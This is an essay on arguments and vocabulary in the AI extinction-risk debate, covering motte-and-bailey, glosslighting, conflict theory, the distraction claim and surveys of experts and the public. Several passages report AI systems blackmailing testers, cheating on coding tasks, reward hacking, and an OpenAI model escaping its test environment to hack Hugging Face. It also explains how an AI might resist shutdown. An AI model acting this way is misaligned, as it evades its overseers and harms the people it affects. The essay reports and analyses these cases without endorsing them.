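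The test also can't show that the bold claim is false, because people can argue badly for true claims. If a geologist predicts an eruption this year, retreats under questioning to "volcanoes are dangerous" and then repeats the forecast, the geologist has argued badly, but the forecast may still be right. Shackel wrote that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it, but *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a blog post, finds obscurities in his discussion that complicate this claim.

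### "AI could be dangerous" and "everyone will die"

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 95% could both sign honestly. But if the second person defends the 95% estimate by citing the experts who signed, they are using support for a modest claim to defend a bold one. Shackel calls the crudest form of this argument "Motte, therefore Bailey".

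Shackel compares the modest claim to a tower where the lord dislikes living. In the AI debate, however, that claim is alarming enough that many people are content to defend nothing stronger. Critics should therefore ask which claim a proposal depends on. A small probability of disaster is enough to justify more safety research, but an immediate end to all work on advanced AI would also give up its benefits, so justifying it takes a much larger probability.

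Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their bold claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and defend it openly rather than retreating to a modest one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a different complaint, that the book's theory fits whatever AI systems do. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

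Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs alien preferences, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. As evidence, they cite models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is bad but thoroughly human. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies trained chatbots to seem friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

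Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence from the cookies is. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that AIs trained by current methods will turn on people once they are powerful enough. They think today's weaker systems would be as friendly as they are with a probability of 80% if that is true and 99% if it is false. This friendliness then lowers their credence only to about 45%. If they thought it equally likely either way, their credence would stay at 50%. In that case the behaviour of weak systems can't refute the optimists' theory either, and the dispute rests on theoretical arguments.

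In one such argument, Barnett and colleagues say that evolution could shape minds only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly, so developers can get much closer to what they train for. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that developers don't really use this control. They choose a simple score and a standard rule for adjusting the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA, and see what works.

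Another disagreement is over how many chances people will get to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that safety methods have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which companies could find and fix problems. AIs would then be about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can switch off but which can't take over the world. The reply, as in the debate over takeoff, is that a jump in intelligence could end this period as suddenly as an earlier jump put humans in charge, and that nobody will know in advance where the point of no return is.

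The forum discussion also included an exchange that resembles a motte-and-bailey. One reader called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too, and wanted critics to answer this stronger argument. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the new version, so it did not defend their position. By the test above, the first reader's argument was not a motte-and-bailey, since they openly held a different view. It would be one if they used the selfish human argument to silence critics and then went back to predicting alien minds.

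Later events have not settled the matter. The break-in at Hugging Face was a case of reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues consider one of the most plausible risks, but it also fits the pessimists' view that developers don't get what they train for.

### Glosslighting

AI companies face the same accusation. Suppose an executive tells investors that AGI will soon do most jobs. When an economist asks for evidence, the executive replies that "AGI" only means a system that passes certain tests. If the executive then goes back to telling investors that AGI will do most jobs, that is a motte-and-bailey. Shackel's substitution shows the problem, because "a system that passes these tests will do most jobs" plainly needs an argument.

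*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes a similar practice, which it calls "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Someone gives a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, lets the audience assume the ordinary one, and can fall back on the technical one if anybody objects. The paper applies the idea to "hallucination", "alignment", "agent" and "general intelligence", among other terms.

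"Reasoning" is one of their best examples. In a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, Jason Wei and colleagues had a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but the paper's title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". Likewise, Google tells the public that its agents show "reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy. LaCroix and colleagues describe such an agent as a loop that generates text, calls tools, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

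Glosslighting is a broader charge than motte-and-bailey. The word suggests the bold claim, so the speaker never has to assert it. The speaker also doesn't have to return to that claim or intend to mislead. LaCroix and colleagues still hold researchers responsible for public misunderstandings they could foresee. They repeat advice the AI researcher Drew McDermott gave in the 1970s, which was to name part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and then try to convince people that it understood anything.

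Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) responds that LaCroix and colleagues have given a "darker inflection" to earlier research on ambiguity, which stressed its harmless uses. Those earlier researchers also rejected the assumption that people should reduce every word to one meaning as quickly as possible. Narrow definitions can mislead too. "Produces intermediate text" is accurate but omits that this text helps models solve problems they would otherwise get wrong, which "reasoning" conveys better.

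LaCroix and colleagues believe that loose language contributes to both utopian and catastrophic predictions, and that in either case the goal is "the generation of hype for the accumulation of capital". They explain a disagreement about AI by pointing to who gains from it, which Alexander calls conflict theory.

### Doctors and soldiers

Alexander set out the two theories in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2018. He took the distinction from a commenter called no_bear_so_low, and the EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* connects it to an older contrast in sociology. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with the state as the patient and doctors who disagree about the cure. They value debate, free speech and expertise because these help to find the right diagnosis. Conflict theorists treat politics as war. They think a few powerful people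 exploit everyone else, so the weak need unity and passion more than clever arguments. In Alexander's example, whenever somebody proposes taxing the rich to feed the poor, a hired expert presents slides proving that this would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt.

Alexander divided each camp again. "Easy" mistake theorists think stupid people make simple errors, and "hard" ones think the questions are difficult. "Easy" conflict theorists see villains, while "hard" ones see a clash between worldviews that both make sense. He placed himself among the hard mistake theorists, but admitted he had treated conflict theorists as people making an easy mistake. He still thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful view in general. *In defence of conflict theory* (Ngo, 2018) disputes that view.

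Readers on the left complained that Alexander had caricatured them, and he collected their objections in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). One pointed out that socialists constantly talk about badly designed incentives, which Alexander had classed under mistake theory even though they involve people whose interests differ. Another said that even if an opponent is a hired shill, the first priority is still to show that the opponent is factually wrong, so believing in conflict doesn't mean opposing debate.

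Alexander accepted these points and said he had exaggerated both camps on purpose, sometimes confused conflict theorists with Marxists, and mostly ignored conflict theory on the right. In his restatement, both camps know that selfish interests exist, but mistake theorists look for neutral rules that avoid the conflict, such as free speech or trust in scientific consensus, while conflict theorists try to win it. He also cited a survey of his readers as evidence that the distinction was real, though he said on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) that none of the survey's questions really matched it.

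A multipolar trap of the kind Alexander blames on Moloch fits neither of his original caricatures, because the fish farmers who pollute their lake fully understand the problem and nobody profits from it in the end. The trap fits his revised version better, because the farmers need a rule that everyone must follow, and they would not be helped by being taught about the problem or by one side defeating another.

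### Is extinction talk a distraction?

Many critics of AI companies say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Alex Hanna and Bender had made this argument in *Scientific American* by 2023, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. Many critics made it again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published in *The Intercept*, said that the chief executives' warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard thought asking whether the executives were sincere was a waste of time, because talk of existential risk was convenient for them either way.

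Others put more weight on motive. The news site Zeteo published a pair of essays on the subject. Soares defended the warnings, and Paris Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories generate press and impress investors. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Matt Stoller (2026) saw a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how to regulate it. His point could be right even if the extinction risk is real.

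People on the other side think the problem is technical and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The two views lead to different predictions.

| | If companies use extinction talk to protect themselves | If developers face a problem they can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Mainly people who profit from AI | Also people with nothing to gain |
| When they warn | When public anger or regulation threatens | After new abilities or accidents |
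| Which rules companies accept | Those that burden rivals more | Costly ones too, if rivals must also obey |
| Concern about present harms | Falls as extinction talk grows | Need not change |

The evidence about who is giving the warnings favours the technical view, since Geoffrey Hinton left Google and Coxon gave up shares. The timing fits both views, because the warnings of 2026 followed a public backlash as well as the break-in at Hugging Face. The record on regulation is mixed. The Nation asked why Sam Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over regulation if AI was so dangerous. Dario Amodei has since asked for binding limits, though critics say these would suit Anthropic. Lennard also notes that AI stocks fell after the warnings, so if the warnings were marketing, they worked badly at first.

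In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport combines the mistake and conflict views. Like a mistake theorist, he thinks the labs sincerely believe in superintelligence and are wrong. But he also considers them "far too weird" to listen to reason, so he wants the government to intervene, as a conflict theorist might.

People who call talk of extinction a "distraction" also assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is how likely extinction is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the subject deserves attention even at the expense of other problems, whereas if the chance is practically zero, time spent on it is wasted even if no other problem is neglected. Whether extinction talk reduces concern about present harms is a separate question that researchers can test.

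### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

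Each participant saw one of three sets of five news headlines with opening lines, or none. The sets covered AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, and its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

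The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines. The *p*-values are adjusted to make chance results harder to mistake for real ones, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
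|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |

The only result that supports the distraction claim is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed significance. The drop did not appear again in the third study, which had more participants. From the published figures, the true effect on impact in the third study probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one but not a small one. The adjustment for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, a 5% threshold would produce three or four significant results by chance.

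Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they saw. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It noted that Hoes had called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had probably ran against this result. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that the long-term discussion doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

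Her wording is better, because the experiments measured what people felt just after reading five headlines. Participants could worry about both dangers without having to choose between them. A committee of lawmakers has limited time, and it can't use an afternoon spent on extinction to discuss bias in hiring software. The experiments also can't show what months of coverage do, or how editors and funders divide limited space and money.

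To test the claim for lawmakers, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and staff before and after an alarm such as that of September 2026. They would also have to agree on whether to measure the share or the number devoted to present harms. Suppose Congress held ten hearings on AI in one year, eight of them on present harms, and twenty the next year, nine of them on present harms. The share devoted to present harms would have fallen from 80% to 45%, but the number would have risen from eight to nine. Critics could call the falling share a distraction, while defenders could credit the alarm with the extra hearing on present harms.

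### Tools or labels

Shackel introduced his terms, half in jest, as additions to a "vocabulary of dismissal", and many people use them that way. Critics who call an argument a motte-and-bailey can feel they have answered it without saying whether the bold claim is true. Calling someone a conflict theorist can have the same effect. One of Alexander's Marxist readers complained that his essay made discussion with suspected conflict theorists seem impossible, which is how a conflict theorist would treat an enemy.

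Careful writers sometimes label their opponents too. Barnett and colleagues warn against unfairly dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, yet they call the pair's methods closer to theology than science. The useful part of their essay is the argument about genomes and gradient descent, which readers can check without deciding what kind of people Yudkowsky and Soares are.

People in the AI debate have therefore used both frames more to label opponents than to settle disputes. Hoes and Gilardi did not need either frame to run their experiments. The frames work better when people apply them to themselves. A campaigner can check whether they make bolder claims to supporters than to sceptics, and a company can ask whether it would still support a safety rule that hurt its sales. Outsiders can ask the same questions, but they need a record of what the campaigner or company said and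 did.

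## Jargon as a barrier and as a sign of membership

Jargon is specialised vocabulary that people rarely use outside a particular group or trade. It can speed up conversation among insiders, put outsiders off, and show who belongs. Rationalists usually defend their vocabulary by saying it speeds up conversation, while critics point to the other two effects. Researchers have studied all three effects, though mostly in fields other than AI.

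### Speed among insiders

Strangers invent jargon when they have to talk repeatedly about something that has no name. In a classic experiment, one person describes an abstract shape so that a partner can pick it out of a set, and the pair repeat this many times. A speaker might at first describe a shape as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand, and by the end just say "martini".

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman ran a version of this online with 83 pairs and twelve shapes in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019). In the first round, 75% of the listeners sent at least one message, often a question, compared with only 4% in the sixth and last round. But other experiments have shown that these labels don't carry over to a new partner, who has to hear the long description again.

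*Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (Weber and Camerer, 2003) reports an experiment on what happens when groups with different private languages merge. Pairs of people acted as small firms, in which a manager had to tell an employee which pictures to choose, and each pair developed its own shorthand. Two firms were then merged, so that one manager directed both employees. Performance fell further than the participants had predicted, even though they were paid for accurate predictions. They mostly blamed people from the other firm, although the real difficulty was the difference in shorthand.

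If the same happens with arguments, a researcher who has said "takeoff" to colleagues for years will underestimate how much an outsider doesn't understand, and may decide that the outsider is slow to understand.

### What jargon does to readers

For *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues had 650 Americans read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the others read plain versions. Some readers could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term.

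Readers rated how easy the text felt on a seven-point scale, with an average of 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Defining the jargon made no significant difference. People who found the text harder also resisted its message more, thought the technologies riskier and supported them less.

The difference in ease is clear, but its effects were small. Jargon raised perceived risk by only about a tenth of a point through difficulty and resistance. Bullock and colleagues call this a large effect because their model explains 20% of the variation in perceived risk, but that figure covers everything in the model, not just jargon. They also measured resistance, risk and support at nearly the same time, so they can't be sure which caused which.

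In the experiment, jargon made the technology seem more dangerous and the text less convincing. Both effects hurt someone promoting surgical robots. For someone warning about AI, the first would help and the second would hurt, and no experiment has shown which is stronger.

The same team also found that jargon made readers feel less informed about science and less qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, who led that work, said in Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science* that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong".

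Plain language has drawbacks too. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) cite earlier findings that readers of easy texts may overestimate how well they understand the subject and may see the writer as less of an expert.

### Showing that one belongs

People also use jargon to raise their standing. *Compensatory Conspicuous Communication*, by Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky, treats this as a separate function from saving time or showing membership. Two of its nine studies examined the titles of 64,000 theses and found that authors from lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms.

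Thesis titles alone can't show that low status causes people to use jargon, so the researchers also ran experiments. *People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes one in which business students chose between a plain pitch for a start-up and one full of jargon. Of the students who expected to compete against recent graduates who had already founded companies, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who expected to compete against undergraduates. In another experiment, people who imagined themselves in a low position said they worried more about how the audience would judge them. Warren notes that the studies leave open whether jargon impresses anyone.

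Nobody has repeated these experiments with rationalists, but research on other online groups suggests that newcomers pick up the local vocabulary quickly. Several studies reviewed in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) found that newcomers' language moved closer to the community's within their first few comments. How much their language differs at the start varies by community. *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape* (2017) found a large gap between outsiders and regulars in a cooking forum, which has a stable vocabulary of its own, but none in a general question-and-answer forum.

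If people learn the jargon within a few comments, using it is weak evidence that they are long-time members and even weaker evidence that they agree with the group. Tim Tyler, the first person known to have written "P(doom)", used it to mock the people worried about doom.

Brown also reports that listeners are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when the speaker has low status. Complaints about rationalist jargon may therefore partly reflect a low opinion of rationalists.

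### Do AI experts know the vocabulary?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety. He had emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

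Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their final goals are. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

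| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In the survey, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The paper's abstract overstates the gap by giving 21% as the share who "had heard of" it.

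People who knew the terms tended to be more concerned about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

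Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, but his data fit other explanations equally well. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and a job in the field gives people both the vocabulary and worried colleagues.

Safety researchers alone could account for most of the −0.23 correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that the risks are overstated. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers were a tenth of the sample, so this gap gives a correlation of about −0.43 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, the two together would produce a correlation of about −0.21 (−0.43 × 0.5), even if learning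 the term never changed anybody's mind. Measuring the correlation among academics alone would show whether any of it remains.

Another of Field's results suggests that people can accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the experts, 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. Each participant also read a short text, such as an essay by Stuart Russell or a news article. None of the texts clearly changed opinions, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how reading a whole literature might affect them.

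In Field's survey, published in February 2025, 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many of them have probably changed their minds since.

A second survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), found no sign that people more familiar with AI risk are more concerned about it. It covered the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the risk gave about the same probability of catastrophe as people who had read little. Afterwards, the better-read people tended to give lower estimates, because the talk had raised newcomers' estimates most. This doesn't contradict Field, because people who knew the arguments and found them silly probably wouldn't have attended.

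### "Doomer" and "notkilleveryoneism"

Opponents also make up names for each other. Field cites "doomer" and "accelerationist" (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible) as signs that the debate is becoming tribal.

Jacob Coxon rejected the label "doomer", and others object to it for two reasons. It suggests someone who has given up, whereas many of the people it describes are campaigning to prevent a disaster they think avoidable. It also covers both people whose P(doom) is 10% and people whose P(doom) is 99%. Some people accept the label anyway, and the host of Doom Debates built a show around the word.

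Yudkowsky and others on Twitter coined "AI notkilleveryoneism" because they thought "AI safety" and "alignment" had become too broad, with companies using them for work such as stopping a chatbot from swearing. The new term is hard to water down because the goal is in the name. But it sounds like an in-joke to outsiders, even though it is made up of everyday English words, and it is still used mainly on social media and in newsletters.

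### TESCREAL

The most disputed label, TESCREAL, came from critics. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported these ideas, coined the acronym in late 2022 while working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism, the aim of using technology to turn people into something more than human, is the core of the list. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism is the view that shaping the distant future is a moral priority.

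Torres defends the acronym in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, partly by pointing to historical links between the movements. Yudkowsky took part in the extropian movement before he founded rationalism, and the Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres also argues that the acronym is convenient, because early drafts of the paper with Gebru were almost unreadable when they spelled out every ideology. Torres's test for who counts as a "TESCREAList" is whether the person thinks people should create a new, posthuman species.

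Critics answer that the acronym TESCREAL makes separate groups look like one. Ozy Brennan criticized it in "The TESCREAL Bungle", and Eli Sennesh and James Hughes suggested that the idea was a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that the acronym's creators never said the groups were identical, and that Sennesh and Hughes were writing before Torres and Gebru had published anything on it. Commenters on Torres's essay asked why the word "transhumanism" wasn't enough. One guessed that fewer than 20% of employees at technology companies are transhumanists, while Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is, but neither cited a survey.

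Torres also concedes that calling "TESCREAL" a "term of abuse" is "not entirely inaccurate", because Gebru and Torres introduced the word for people they considered dangerous, and often racist or sexist. The investor Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile in 2023 and later removed it.

The acronym is least useful when it covers both sides of a dispute. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon have nearly the same worldview, because both ultimately want superintelligence to spread through the universe. The main difference is that Yudkowsky would stop work on it until people know how to give it human values. That difference may be small in a history of ideas, but it is central for a government deciding whether to ban such work.

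"TESCREAL" has all three effects of jargon. It saves time for Gebru and Torres, who coined it. Outsiders need it explained, and using it shows which side a writer is on. Torres acknowledges this last effect, noting that anyone who uses the word is in effect citing Gebru and Torres.

### Does a shared vocabulary discredit a warning?

In the autumn of 2026, several writers used the rationalists' culture to explain the alarm about AI. Futures Garden's *Rationalists* (2026), an online primer, describes the community as insular and calls Yudkowsky's early essays the movement's "foundational scripture". It says the essays established a vocabulary that includes "updating on evidence" and "p(doom)", but "p(doom)" did not come from Yudkowsky.

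Duncan argues that nobody can judge Coxon's warning without understanding the subculture behind it. Besides its vocabulary, he describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 where nearly 500 people, including employees of AI organisations, heard songs and readings about the possible end of humanity.

Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, reads a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei in the same way. The profile describes Amodei's involvement in rationalism and effective altruism and Yudkowsky's influence on him, and Torres presents it under a heading that calls Amodei a TESCREAList. By Torres's own test, however, the label depends on whether Amodei wants to create posthumans, not on his influences.

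How closed a group is affects how much weight its members' testimony deserves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and that an insider is twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it is not. If five insiders independently give this warning, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78%. If all five are repeating the same blog, they count as one witness, and the odds rise only to 2:9, or 18%. A group that drives out anyone who disagrees would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, so its testimony would leave the estimate at 10%.

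People who share a vocabulary don't necessarily share opinions. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog and argued for years, in the same terms, about FOOM, the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability, without agreeing.

### Do new ideas need new words?

Rationalists who defend their vocabulary say that every science invents words, that a short name makes an idea easier to learn and use, and that a small group trying to solve a hard problem should care more about working quickly than about reaching a wide audience. Other members of the same forums reply that people often use a term for years without defining it, and may mean different things by it. A fair way to test a term is to replace it with ordinary words and see what meaning the reader loses.

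Rationalists use "epistemics" for the way a person or group forms beliefs, as in "his epistemics are bad", but plain words work at least as well. "He reasons badly" is just as short, and "he doesn't check his sources" is more informative.

"Moloch" also has a plain equivalent, Amodei's "race to the bottom", which readers can understand without looking up an ancient god. Alexander's image is more memorable but no more precise.

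Bostrom's term "instrumental convergence" is harder to replace. "Survival instinct" is wrong, because the idea is that an AI could resist being switched off without any instinct or fear of death. "Power-seeking" covers only part of the idea and suggests ambition. The statement in Field's survey that self-preservation drives will "spontaneously emerge" shows the difficulty, because it leaves out why they would. Specialists who discuss the idea every week therefore benefit from having a name for it.

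A general audience can still understand the idea without its name. Russell explains it with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, and it would have the same reason if it were told to fetch tea.

### The turn to plain words

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did more than any other organisation to spread technical terms such as "alignment", has since chosen plainer language for the public. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, and its aim became persuading governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title contains no technical words.

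The Harvard event in March 2026 tested this approach. Soares, the institute's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

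Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. They may have learned a great deal in an hour, or they may have overestimated their understanding, which Fick and colleagues warn can happen to readers of easy texts.

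The results are weak evidence for plain language. The audience had chosen to attend, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and nobody heard a version full of jargon for comparison.

### What message tests found

A message in plain words may still not move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

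Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can mobilise the public, because research shows that reminders of death make people defensive. They add that people find it hard to relate to a danger with no precedent. But their method only ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade many people.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups that heard messages about AI in July and August 2026. Messages in the first round cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were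 horrified, and they stopped treating catastrophic risks as far-fetched.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and admitted in it that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the better response. In both rounds, conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of those policies may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

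### Concern without the vocabulary

Pollsters can ask about AI without rationalist terms, and they find that most Americans are worried about it. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

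The two questions measure different things, since a person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or schools and never think about extinction. Coxon's warning may have raised both figures, but it can't fully explain them. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That poll used the exact wording of the one-sentence statement that researchers and executives had signed in May 2023, which contains no jargon.

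Wide concern doesn't make AI a priority for voters. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people per country in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60% were worried about losing control of AI, but people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They understood the danger well enough to worry about it, so teaching them the vocabulary would probably not have moved AI up the list.
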